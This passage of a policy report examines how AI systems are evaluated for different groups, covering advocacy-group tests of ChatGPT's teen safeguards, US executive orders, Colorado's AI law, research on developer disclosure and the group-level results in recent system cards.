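NFHA also relied on a *judge model*, a language model that scores other models' answers. If the company behind the judge withdraws it, the test can stop working. A replacement may be stricter or more lenient, and the group would not know whether a change in scores came from the housing advice or from the new judge. NFHA recommends a written plan for replacing the judge. A group could also choose an open-weight model, which it can download and keep, or have the old and new judges score the same answers before it switches.

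In its letter to NIST, NFHA drew lessons about testing but gave no figures for how often the models steered buyers. The letter is therefore good evidence that existing benchmarks are poor at detecting housing discrimination, but weak evidence that these models discriminate.

### Simulated users and missing logs

All three tests used invented people. The Institute bases its teenage characters on expert advice and examples of real conversations between children, but adults type the messages, often in unrealistic numbers. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions from a single account in a few weeks. No real 13-year-old uses an account that way, and a system that looks for patterns in an account might respond unusually.

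Nobody could ethically ask suicidal children to try a chatbot to see whether it helps, so simulation is the only decent way to test these situations before a real child is in one. Outsiders can also check that the simulated conversations took place. For *Fake Friend*, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of exchanges between ChatGPT and CCDH's researchers, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Such a review is good protection against invented results, but it cannot show how common these conversations are.

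OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data show hotline resources appearing more often for under-18s over the period the Institute studied, while the Institute found the opposite. Both could be right. In the Institute's results, hotlines became much more common in answers about drugs and much rarer in answers about depression, so the overall trend depends on how often teenagers raise each subject. Only OpenAI has the logs that could show this, and Fried's article gives no figures from the company, so readers cannot check its claim.

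Outsiders may also misjudge how long a safeguard needs. OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether an adult account belongs to a child. Testers with accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, talking about middle school and puberty and sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never switched on the teen protections. OpenAI says that the process uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test therefore stopped halfway through that period. Two weeks is still a long time for a child to use the adult version, and the Institute has asked OpenAI to say how quickly the protections should start.

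The Institute also asks OpenAI to:

- publish what triggers an alert
- give independent evaluators access before and after release
- share data for building better tests
- release the results of its own safety assessments.

These requests weaken the claim that constituencies don't need developers. An outside test can show that a parent received no alert, but only the company can say whether its software missed the message or a human reviewer decided not to contact the parent. A law requiring developers to disclose this information would make the groups' own tests more useful.

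### Testers with a stake

Advocacy groups have reasons to find failures, because alarming results attract press coverage and donations. The same people often choose the questions, decide what counts as harmful and campaign on the results. A CCDH press release, summarised in Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026), promoted the group's research and told readers it could expose more harm with their support. These incentives do not make the results wrong, but they make the scoring rules important. The Institute had its psychiatrists decide which prompts deserved a referral before testing began, so nobody could change the standard after seeing the answers. It did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with each other, which would also have been a useful check.

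Common Sense Media has a conflict of interest in the other direction, because it takes money from companies it rates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, names OpenAI as one of Common Sense Media's funders. In January 2026 Common Sense Media also announced that it would work with OpenAI on AI for young people, nine months before it told the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

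The Institute discloses its industry funding and says that it alone controls its standards and published results. Companies can comment on the facts in a draft but cannot approve it. Teach Magazine reports that a conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the Institute's advisory board. The policy does not remove the financial interest, since the Institute still needs its funders to renew their support.

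The ratings are the best evidence of independence. OpenAI received the worst possible grade from an organisation it helps to fund, so it did not buy a favourable result. Earlier grades on Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* range from moderate risk for Anthropic's Claude to high for ChatGPT 5 and unacceptable for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. It is harder to tell whether funding affects which products the Institute tests or which questions it leaves out.

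A group without industry money can face other pressures. X, Musk's social network, sued CCDH in 2023 after CCDH used automatically collected data to report on disinformation on the platform, and a court dismissed the case. The US government later denied a visa to CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and officials accused the group of trying to censor American companies. Ahmed sued to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work. A federal judge dismissed his lawsuit in September 2026, according to Sarah K's report for CCDH, *We will not be silenced* (2026).

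Few groups could survive that kind of fight, or pay for thousands of prompts and a panel of psychiatrists. If testing is left to the groups themselves, the best-funded ones will get the most tests, and subgroups with no organisation will get none.

### What the tests have led to

The clearest product change so far is a small update to an OpenAI help page. After reviewing the Institute's draft, OpenAI explained on the page that alerts need about three hours to start working, which matters to parents who link their accounts during a crisis. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after *Fake Friend*, but the timing alone does not show that the test was the reason.

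There is little evidence that buyers act on the ratings. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT high risk in October 2025. The following month, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated a group of chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude an unacceptable risk for that purpose. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. Most of them are presumably adults, whom the ratings do not address. But in the Institute's own survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT when asked about the chatbots they had used.

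Courts may prove more important. In November, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, and CCDH says that *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. CCDH also says that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon cited its research when they announced lawsuits over sexualised images made with Grok. Such tests suit a claim that a company misled parents, because they compare the company's promises with its product's behaviour. In court, OpenAI can challenge the simulated accounts and demand the full record of the tests.

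Legislators have listened to the groups, but it is less certain what that has achieved. Ahmed testified to the New York City Council about AI safety, according to an October report by Newsroom America. In September, CCDH opened an office in Ottawa to lobby on Canada's Bill C-34, which would create a digital regulator and restrict social media accounts for under-16s unless platforms add safeguards. CCDH argues that the bill does not go far enough, while OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, warns that a badly written version could lead to censorship. In late November, a House of Commons committee was still reviewing the bill.

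## The case against separate results for separate groups

Some critics object to separate results for each group, no matter who produces them. They argue that the results use up scarce testing effort, mean little for general-purpose models, encourage unequal treatment and depend on data that people would rather keep private. Companies also fear that published gaps will get them sued. The critics have little else in common, and some are researchers who want fairer AI.

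### Too many tests

Each group that wins its own test adds to the developer's work. The seven traits in the Fair Housing Act produce 128 combinations even if each trait has only two values, and a developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model. Evaluators have limited time before a release, and testing for one group can leave them less time to look for dangers to everybody, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The results may also not be comparable, as the two tests of ChatGPT's teen protections showed.

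President Trump made a similar argument about state laws in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Demands from dozens of interest groups could have the same effect. Raman, Shen and colleagues favour more disclosure than Trump does, but in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) they also warn that heavy requirements could strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

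Trump's remedy was a single national standard, and he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider one for reporting and disclosure by AI developers. Such a standard could include results by group, so the argument against fragmentation does not rule them out. Breaking down an existing test's results requires group labels but no new questions. One run of a speech recognition test can give figures for every group that took part, although those for the smallest groups may be too unreliable to use. The fragmentation argument is stronger against tests written for a single constituency, such as the Anti-Defamation League's questions about antisemitism.

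It is also doubtful that fairness testing takes effort away from testing for graver risks. Raman and colleagues find that AI regulations have so far been less specific about fairness than about safety, security and catastrophic risks. But this finding doesn't show how evaluators inside companies spend their time, so evidence is still needed on whether the two kinds of testing compete in practice.

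Trump's order also treats groups differently. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflict with his policy but exempt lawful state protections for children. Children's advocates could therefore keep the state laws they won while civil rights groups lost theirs.

### A model with no single use

A hiring test has a known task and a known kind of applicant, so a group's score has a clear meaning. A general-purpose model lacks both, because different businesses may use it to summarise patient records, answer pupils' questions and write emails, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Raman and colleagues therefore decline to set a required outcome for such models, such as a selection rate for each group that is at least 80% of any other group's.

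Much can also change between the developer's test and a decision about a person. A company may train the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), and researchers do not yet know how much bias carries over. A recruiter may then follow the model's ranking or ignore it. A gap between groups in the developer's test could therefore shrink or grow, and a new one could appear.

Removing a bias for one purpose can even make the model unfit for another. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to avoid racist language and so may no longer be able to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A fair housing group might well want both a chatbot that avoids such language and a research tool that recognises it.

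This is a good reason not to judge every product built with a model by the model's group score. But some gaps between groups appear in most of a model's uses. If speech recognition software misunderstands many Black speakers, its errors will appear in court transcripts as well as in phone menus. Reuse makes this worse, because a person may encounter the same flawed model when applying for a job, a flat and a college place. Raman and colleagues accept that general figures on how a model's behaviour varies with group traits can show where to look for problems, even when nobody knows how much harm will result.

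The objection hardly applies to a company that runs its own product. OpenAI, for example, knows a good deal about how people use ChatGPT and has used internal data to study how the chatbot responds to users from different backgrounds. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the hiring tests and toys in the 2026 campaigns, which have a definite purpose even when they run on a general-purpose model.

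### Equal treatment

Trump made a more basic objection in *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an April order on disparate impact. He argued that the law should treat people "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". In his view, if companies are liable when outcomes differ by race, they will track the racial totals and adjust their decisions until the totals match, which is itself discrimination. He told federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate impact rules a low priority, and asked the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides similar state rules.

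Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores 600 or more, and 60% of white applicants but only 45% of Black applicants pass. It could close the gap by lowering the cutoff to 570 for Black applicants. A white applicant who scored 590 would then be refused a loan that a Black applicant with the same score would get, purely because of race.

In July 2025 Trump applied a related argument to language models in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Trump listed unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the ideas that developers should not build into them. As evidence that such ideas distort answers, he cited a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. The order applies only to government purchases.

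The December order extended the campaign to the states. Trump claimed that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. He also asked for a list of state laws that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Developers could use the same First Amendment argument against a duty to publish results by group, even if that duty didn't require them to change a model.

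However, the April and July orders mostly object to adjusting results, while many constituencies are asking for results to be measured. Trump himself relied on measurement in the July order, when he complained of a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. Somebody had to make the same request about several races and compare the responses to discover this, which is the test for disparate treatment that the National Fair Housing Alliance wants evaluators to run. People who want colour-blind AI need some results by group to know whether they have it. The July order even lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing their evaluations.

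Closing a gap between groups doesn't always mean favouring one of them. A developer can train speech recognition software on more recordings of Black speakers without making it worse for white speakers. A vendor can make a hiring test work with a screen reader without lowering the pass mark. The equal-treatment objection is strongest when the gap is in who gets a loan or a job, and much weaker when it is in how often the software makes mistakes. Nobody seems to object in principle to age-specific safety tests, such as checking whether a toy is safe for four-year-olds.

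The orders also did not abolish the disparate-impact doctrine. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a law firm's summary, traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court decision and notes that Congress amended the main employment discrimination law in 1991. A president can tell agencies to stop bringing such cases but cannot repeal a statute, so private claims remain possible.

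### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable steps against algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact.

Colorado officials, including Governor Jared Polis, worried about the act's effects on innovation and competition well before the federal government intervened, according to CFO Dive, a business news site. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that legislators failed to rewrite the act in a 2025 special session and instead postponed it from February to June 2026. Polis then asked a group that included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

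Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case and argued that the act denied people equal protection. The department complained that companies had to prevent unintentional gaps but could deliberately discriminate to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". This exemption was the department's best point, since it allowed some unequal treatment under a law meant to prevent discrimination.

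Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion to suspend the case's deadlines. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the House passed it 57 to 6, the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

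Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to software that materially influences decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. People who receive a bad decision will get an explanation within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider. But the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that businesses using AI no longer need a programme to manage its risks.

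Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will not require developers to report results by group. It requires them to describe a system's intended uses, its training data and its "known limitations", including known risks. A developer may therefore have to mention a large gap between groups if it has measured one, but not if it never checked. Developers give these documents to the businesses that use the software, not to the public. Ordinary chatbots are exempt if nobody markets them for these decisions and their terms forbid such use.

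No court ruled on the equal-treatment argument, so Colorado's decision to replace its law does not show that the argument was correct. Federal pressure and the lawsuit probably hastened the change, but the large majorities for the new law suggest few legislators wanted to defend the original. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in an interview with CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

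The dispute may not be over, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to seek its injunction after the state adopts final rules, including rules for a replacement law. Businesses also object to the narrower version, even though it doesn't require results for separate groups. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and a published estimate of the costs (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

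In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed up the December order with a proposed policy statement that would treat AI companies as deceiving customers if they distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's analysis, companies could obey both the FTC and the states by prominently disclosing that a system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy its users expect. EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a state law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override the states.

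The dispute with the FTC also concerns accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. This is right when the bias is itself an error, such as a misheard word or a good applicant wrongly rejected, but not always when a company forces approval rates to match. If one group repays less often, perhaps because of past discrimination, equal approval rates may make the lender's predictions worse. Approval and repayment figures for each group would help to tell these cases apart.

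### Private data and ill-fitting categories

An evaluator cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Raman and colleagues point out that noncitizens and queer people may put themselves at risk by disclosing that they belong to these groups, and that a company that guesses their membership instead exposes them to the same risk of surveillance. A government could later demand the records. The people with the most to fear from a biased system may therefore have the strongest reasons to stay out of its test data.

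The published figures for a group can be wrong if they leave out members who don't disclose that they belong to it. Suppose 100 gay applicants take a hiring test and 40 of them disclose their sexuality. If the software rejects 20% of those 40 and 40% of the other 60, the company will report a rejection rate of 20% for gay applicants when the true rate is 32%.

People who do answer may find that none of the boxes fits. Someone with one Black and one Asian parent may have to choose a single race, and "Hispanic" covers people with very different origins, accents and incomes. Test designers also make mistakes with categories. Raman and colleagues cite research on a method that changes one demographic word in a sentence and compares the results. In a well-known example, the designers had confused nationality with race, so it was unclear what kind of bias the score measured.

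One reply is that many tests need no personal data. The adults who posed as teenagers on ChatGPT collected no data from real children, and an evaluator can invent a Black home buyer and a white one. Such tests can reveal disparate treatment, though usually not disparate impact.

When an evaluator needs personal data, Raman and colleagues suggest collecting as few traits as possible, keeping the data apart from a company's other records and restricting who can see them. Demographic data could go to auditors and agencies without becoming public. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks and careless use but offer less protection against a hostile government, which could seize the records from an auditor too. A constituency might therefore reasonably want results by disability and oppose results by immigration status, even for the same product.

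When categories are poor, there is a stronger case for publishing their definitions and letting people choose more than one category than for publishing nothing, because software can treat people as members of a crude group even if no one counts them that way.

### The fear of lawsuits

A company that publishes a gap between groups gives potential plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit. Trump's April order supports this concern by describing disparate impact liability as "potentially crippling". The company also looks worse than a competitor that never tests or keeps its results private. Requiring every company to test and publish would remove that disadvantage, but not the legal risk.

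One possible answer is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from certain claims if it tests in good faith and reports what it finds. It is hard to decide what the rule should protect. If it only keeps the published figures out of court, a rejected applicant can still sue but must prove the gap between groups from other evidence. If it excuses the gap itself, a vendor could report that its test rejects blind applicants at twice the rate of other applicants and keep selling it. Protection that expires unless the company fixes the problem would be a reasonable compromise, if somebody checks the fix.

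Colorado's new law has a limited version of this. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking action. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Crenshaw wants to protect companies further by limiting the harsher terms "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected violations. Neither protection depends on publishing test results, so neither gives a company much reason to look for gaps.

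Raman and colleagues support legal protection for a different set of people, the outside auditors who test a company's system. They draw on a 2022 proposal by Raji and colleagues, who also wanted auditors to have better access and common standards. Legal protection would help groups such as CCDH (then the Center for Countering Digital Hate), which X sued in 2023 over its data collection. A constituency should check which kind of safe harbour a bill contains, because a law that protects the company from claims by the group's members may leave the group's testers open to legal action by the company.

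### Testing where people use the system

Raman and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the objection about context seriously but keeps group results. They divide the work between the *provider*, which makes a general-purpose model available to others, and the *deployer*, which builds it into a product or uses it in its own business.

| | What it should disclose | What it should study |
|---|---|---|
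| Provider | Which deployers use the model, and in what fields | How decisions made while developing the model affect bias in later uses |
| Deployer | Users' social groups, how the system personalises answers, and what people use it for | How the product treats different groups, before and after release |

Disclosing who uses a model lets investigators trace a problem to its source. If a hiring product discriminates, its vendor may blame the underlying model while the model's provider blames the vendor's changes. An auditor who can find other products built on the same model can check whether they share the fault. Information about personalisation helps investigators tell whether a chatbot remembers the interests a user stated or guesses them from the user's name.

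The proposal combines several kinds of evaluation because each misses something. A provider's benchmark can find a gap before anyone gets hurt, but it often uses artificial tasks. User reports describe real use, but people rarely report what they cannot see, such as a group's absence from a model's answers, which an outside audit of past records could find. Raman and colleagues would set the level of scrutiny by how severe the possible harm is, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and which groups it would harm. A simple program that allocates organs for transplant might then deserve more scrutiny than a far larger model that drafts emails.

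Interest groups would gain tests of products that affect their members, but perhaps not the published tables that some of them want. Raman and colleagues would allow companies to keep some disclosures from the public. They accept that disclosure guarantees nothing unless people can also obtain redress. They think regulation is necessary because market pressure will not produce enough information.

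The plan also places a heavy burden on deployers. A firm that hires ten people a year cannot learn much from its rejection rates, and it may not know how to test software. Raman and colleagues want duties to grow with a company's resources, which spares small firms but could leave their applicants without figures. Disclosure by providers could partly solve this problem, since an auditor who knew which small employers used the same model could request their records and analyse them together.

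## Which groups appear in developers' reports

Developers already publish some results about groups of people, although almost no laws require it. To measure how much, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders. The researchers scored how much detail these reports and sources gave on seven kinds of social impact. Two of these, performance disparity and bias (which covers stereotypes and other harmful associations), concern groups directly.

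The scale runs from 0 to 3. A report that never mentions a subject scores 0, and one that says vaguely that the developer checks for bias scores 1. A benchmark result with little explanation scores 2, and one with enough detail for a reader to understand the test scores 3. The scale measures only detail, so a developer could score 3 by clearly describing a poor test or a terrible result.

Reuel and colleagues give an average of 0.77 for first-party reports and 2.64 for third-party ones. The first figure may overstate how much companies report. In the breakdown of release reports, 0.77 is the average for academic developers, while companies and non-profits averaged 0.56 and governments 0.36. Some of the gap also comes from how the researchers found their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations on each subject, so almost all of those studies had something to report,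 whereas a release report that ignored a subject still counted as a zero. But these problems don't easily explain the basic finding that many developers reported nothing on any of the seven subjects.

Average detail in developers' own release reports, from 0 to 3:

| Developer | Performance disparity | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Cohere | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| TII | 1.50 | 0.00 |
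| Mistral | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Google | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Baichuan | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| EleutherAI | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Stability AI | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Ai2, AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Z.ai scored zero on performance disparity. The four highest-scoring developers include BigScience, a volunteer research project that built a model for 46 languages. The other three are companies or institutes from Canada, Abu Dhabi and France. All four have worked a good deal on languages other than English. That may explain their scores, since a table of results by language is one of the easiest ways to report a performance disparity.

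Reporting on bias has become less detailed. The average detail score fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.94 for those from early 2024 and 0.32 for those from the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to 1.09 in the study's last quarter, which contains just 11 models. The mix of developers differs each quarter, which could skew these averages, but detail also declined within single companies. Meta gave detailed bias results for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but little more than vague mentions for its newest release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed a similar decline. By contrast, the average score for performance disparity has stayed between 0.5 and 1.0 since the spring of 2023.

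In ten interviews in September 2025, people who work for model developers gave some reasons. One person at a company said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". President Trump had signed his order against "woke AI" two months earlier. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it are lacking. That interviewee also thought business customers worry most about toxic output, which is already in their corporate risk models, and less about bias or unequal performance.

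Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are. But lack of know-how is a weak explanation in Meta's case, because the company had published detailed bias results for several earlier models.

### What recent system cards contain

Someone has to read a developer's report to find out whether it covers a constituency's members, because a score for detail doesn't show this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long and includes separate results on political viewpoint, child safety, self-harm and eating disorders, but a single test covers age, disability, race, religion and sex.

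The table compares these results with some from OpenAI and Google. The entries for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from those models' 2025 cards, which covered languages and children differently.

| Group | Model and test | What the developer published | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by age, disability, race, religion or sex | Claude Mythos 5.1, BBQ | One set of scores for all traits together | How the model portrays people |
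| Children | Claude Fable 5.1, child safety tests | Separate scores | How it handles requests that could endanger children |
| Children | Gemini 3 Pro, child safety tests | A statement that it met Google's thresholds | Whether Google considered it safe to release |
| Under-18s | GPT-6 Astra, age-appropriate limits | A statement that it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol | How it behaves towards young users |
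| People at risk of self-harm or disordered eating | Claude Fable 5.1, mental health tests | Separate scores | How it responds to them |
| Speakers of different languages | Claude Fable 5.1, translated exams | Averages over 42 and 11 languages | How well it works |
| Speakers of different languages | GPT-5, translated exams | A score for each language | How well it works |
| People with opposing political views | Claude Mythos 5.1, paired prompts | Separate scores | How it treats their views |

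Only the language rows are disaggregated evaluation in the textbook sense, and only GPT-5's card gave a figure for each group. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but its card gives only an average of 94.0% on GMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, from French to Chichewa. If each language has the same number of questions, each makes up about 2.4% of the test, so Claude could get every Chichewa question wrong and still average 94%. The card also gives an average of 93.0% over English and ten Indian languages. By the formula at the start of this report, the score in any one of those languages must be at least 23%. Claude is very unlikely to score that low in Tamil, but the average doesn't show whether its Tamil score is 93% or 83%, which a Tamil speaker might want to know.

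In the rows on children, Anthropic mainly tests whether adults can use the model to exploit children, for instance by asking about grooming tactics under the cover of research. In long conversations of this kind, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time through the API, the interface on which other companies build their products, and 100% of the time on Anthropic's website, where standing instructions add protection. Anthropic's own chatbot is open only to adults, but another company could put the model in a homework app. That company would get the API version and would have to write its own instructions.

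OpenAI does allow teenagers to use ChatGPT, so it has a reason to test how its models treat them. In a summary of its safety work, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor. That is much closer to what children's advocates want to know, but the comparison doesn't show parents how often either model fails.

Some of the most useful figures in Anthropic's card concern people in a mental health crisis. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (±14 points) of long conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API and in 94% (±7 points) on the website. The reviewers also describe specific faults, such as the model's tendency to agree that self-harm can bring relief. A mental health charity could make good use of these findings. The sections on bias and user safety contain nothing comparable about blind or deaf people.

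### How the BBQ test works

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published it in 2021. In one question, the organisers of a book club, aged 78 and 22, meet the new members, and the model must say which organiser was forgetful. The story doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that names the 78-year-old has relied on a stereotype.

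A second version of the story adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some of the members' names, so the right answer is now the 22-year-old. This version detects models that give the stereotyped answer despite the evidence, as well as models that answer "unknown" to everything.

Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those with enough information, up from 84.1% for its predecessor. Evaluators also calculate a bias score, which is positive if the errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91% on the questions with enough information, meaning it was slightly less likely to name the right person when that answer would confirm a stereotype. For example, if the 78-year-old had been the forgetful one, the model would have been a little more likely to answer that nobody could tell.

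These are good results, but pooling the traits hides a lot. Parrish and colleagues wrote 58,492 questions, with under 3% on disability and about 2% on religion. If Anthropic kept that mix, Mythos 5.1 could in theory have failed every informative question on both subjects and still scored 89.9%. Opposite errors also cancel out in bias scores, so a model that leaned towards stereotypes about old people and equally far away from stereotypes about disabled people could score near zero. Anthropic must already have the model's answer to each question, so publishing the scores trait by trait would take almost no extra work.

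Even a full breakdown would show only how the model portrays old people, and not whether a 78-year-old gets clear answers from it.

### How the political test works

The test of *political even-handedness* uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite sides. A tester might ask for a funny story in favour of stricter gun laws, then for one in favour of looser laws. If the model writes a lively page for one side and three flat sentences for the other, the pair counts against it.

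Anthropic uses 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. A Claude model grades the answers on whether both sides get similar depth and quality, whether each answer acknowledges other views, and whether the tested model refuses. Without the website's standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from the humorous stories and from requests to persuade the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

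Anthropic introduced this version of the test in November 2025 and used it on its competitors' models as well as its own. According to Fortune (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's own model came third, but a company that grades competitors with its own model needs a check on its grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as unequal treatment, which it probably should if the other side got a real answer.

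OpenAI used its own 500-prompt test to measure GPT-5's objectivity, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Fox News reports that OpenAI found much less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies used different prompts and scoring.

Like the Anti-Defamation League's test on antisemitism, these tests measure how a model handles a subject, not how well it serves conservative or progressive users. But developers do test political viewpoint with dedicated prompts and publish the scores, whereas religion is a small part of BBQ and its results are not reported separately.

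### Why some groups get counted

Many of the categories come from discrimination law. Parrish and colleagues took most of the traits in the BBQ benchmark from the list that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to enforce employment law, so every developer that runs BBQ uses those categories. Discrimination law doesn't explain every category, though, because political viewpoint isn't on the list.

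Convenience also affects which groups appear. Anyone can download BBQ and run it on a new model without recruiting anyone, and translated exams are nearly as easy to use. To learn whether a blind person can use a product with a screen reader, a developer has to find blind testers, pay them and watch them use it. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that designing new evaluations is extremely time-consuming, and another interviewee noted that some regions of the world have fewer ready-made tests. The reports are therefore likely to keep covering only the groups that already have a benchmark.

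Customers also influence which groups appear. Madaio and colleagues observed this when they took development teams through the design of a disaggregated evaluation. The teams worked on products such as chatbots, fraud detection and software that identifies skills in résumés. Seven of the ten teams attended two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to keep working between sessions on which groups and measures to choose, but none had discussed it by the second workshop. Some had other fairness work under way, and all had products to ship.

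Madaio and colleagues also found that teams had little contact with the people their systems affect, such as job applicants whose résumés the software reads, or with experts on those people's problems. Companies wanted to deploy the same product in many countries, and the teams often didn't know which groups were marginalised in each. A team in Seattle may know to check results for Black Americans but not know that caste matters for users in India.

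Governments can lead developers to add a group to their reports or drop one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias within four months of Trump's July 2025 order. Fortune describes companies across the industry having to adapt to the order's purchasing rules at a time when complaints of bias had become a business risk. The companies give other reasons for the tests. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) aims for equal depth and quality of analysis for opposing views, and OpenAI argues that bias undermines trust. These reasons may be sincere, and even-handedness is also good business because half the country votes for each side. Still, tests of political viewpoint gained prominence in the same period that one developer admitted to downplaying bias, and both changes fit the administration's wishes.

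### Who organises

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard account of why some interests have organisations and others don't. When everyone in a group receives a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, a member will pay for the campaign alone only if their own share of the benefit is worth more than the whole campaign costs. Somebody in a small group with large individual stakes often meets that condition, but nobody in a large group with small stakes does, and each member of the large group is better off letting the others do the work.

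Suppose a reporting rule would cost each of five software vendors $1 million and would be worth $20 to each of 500,000 job applicants. The applicants would gain $10 million in total, twice what the vendors would lose. But any one vendor could save $800,000 by spending $200,000 on a lobbying campaign that blocks the rule, while no applicant would spend $200,000 to gain $20.

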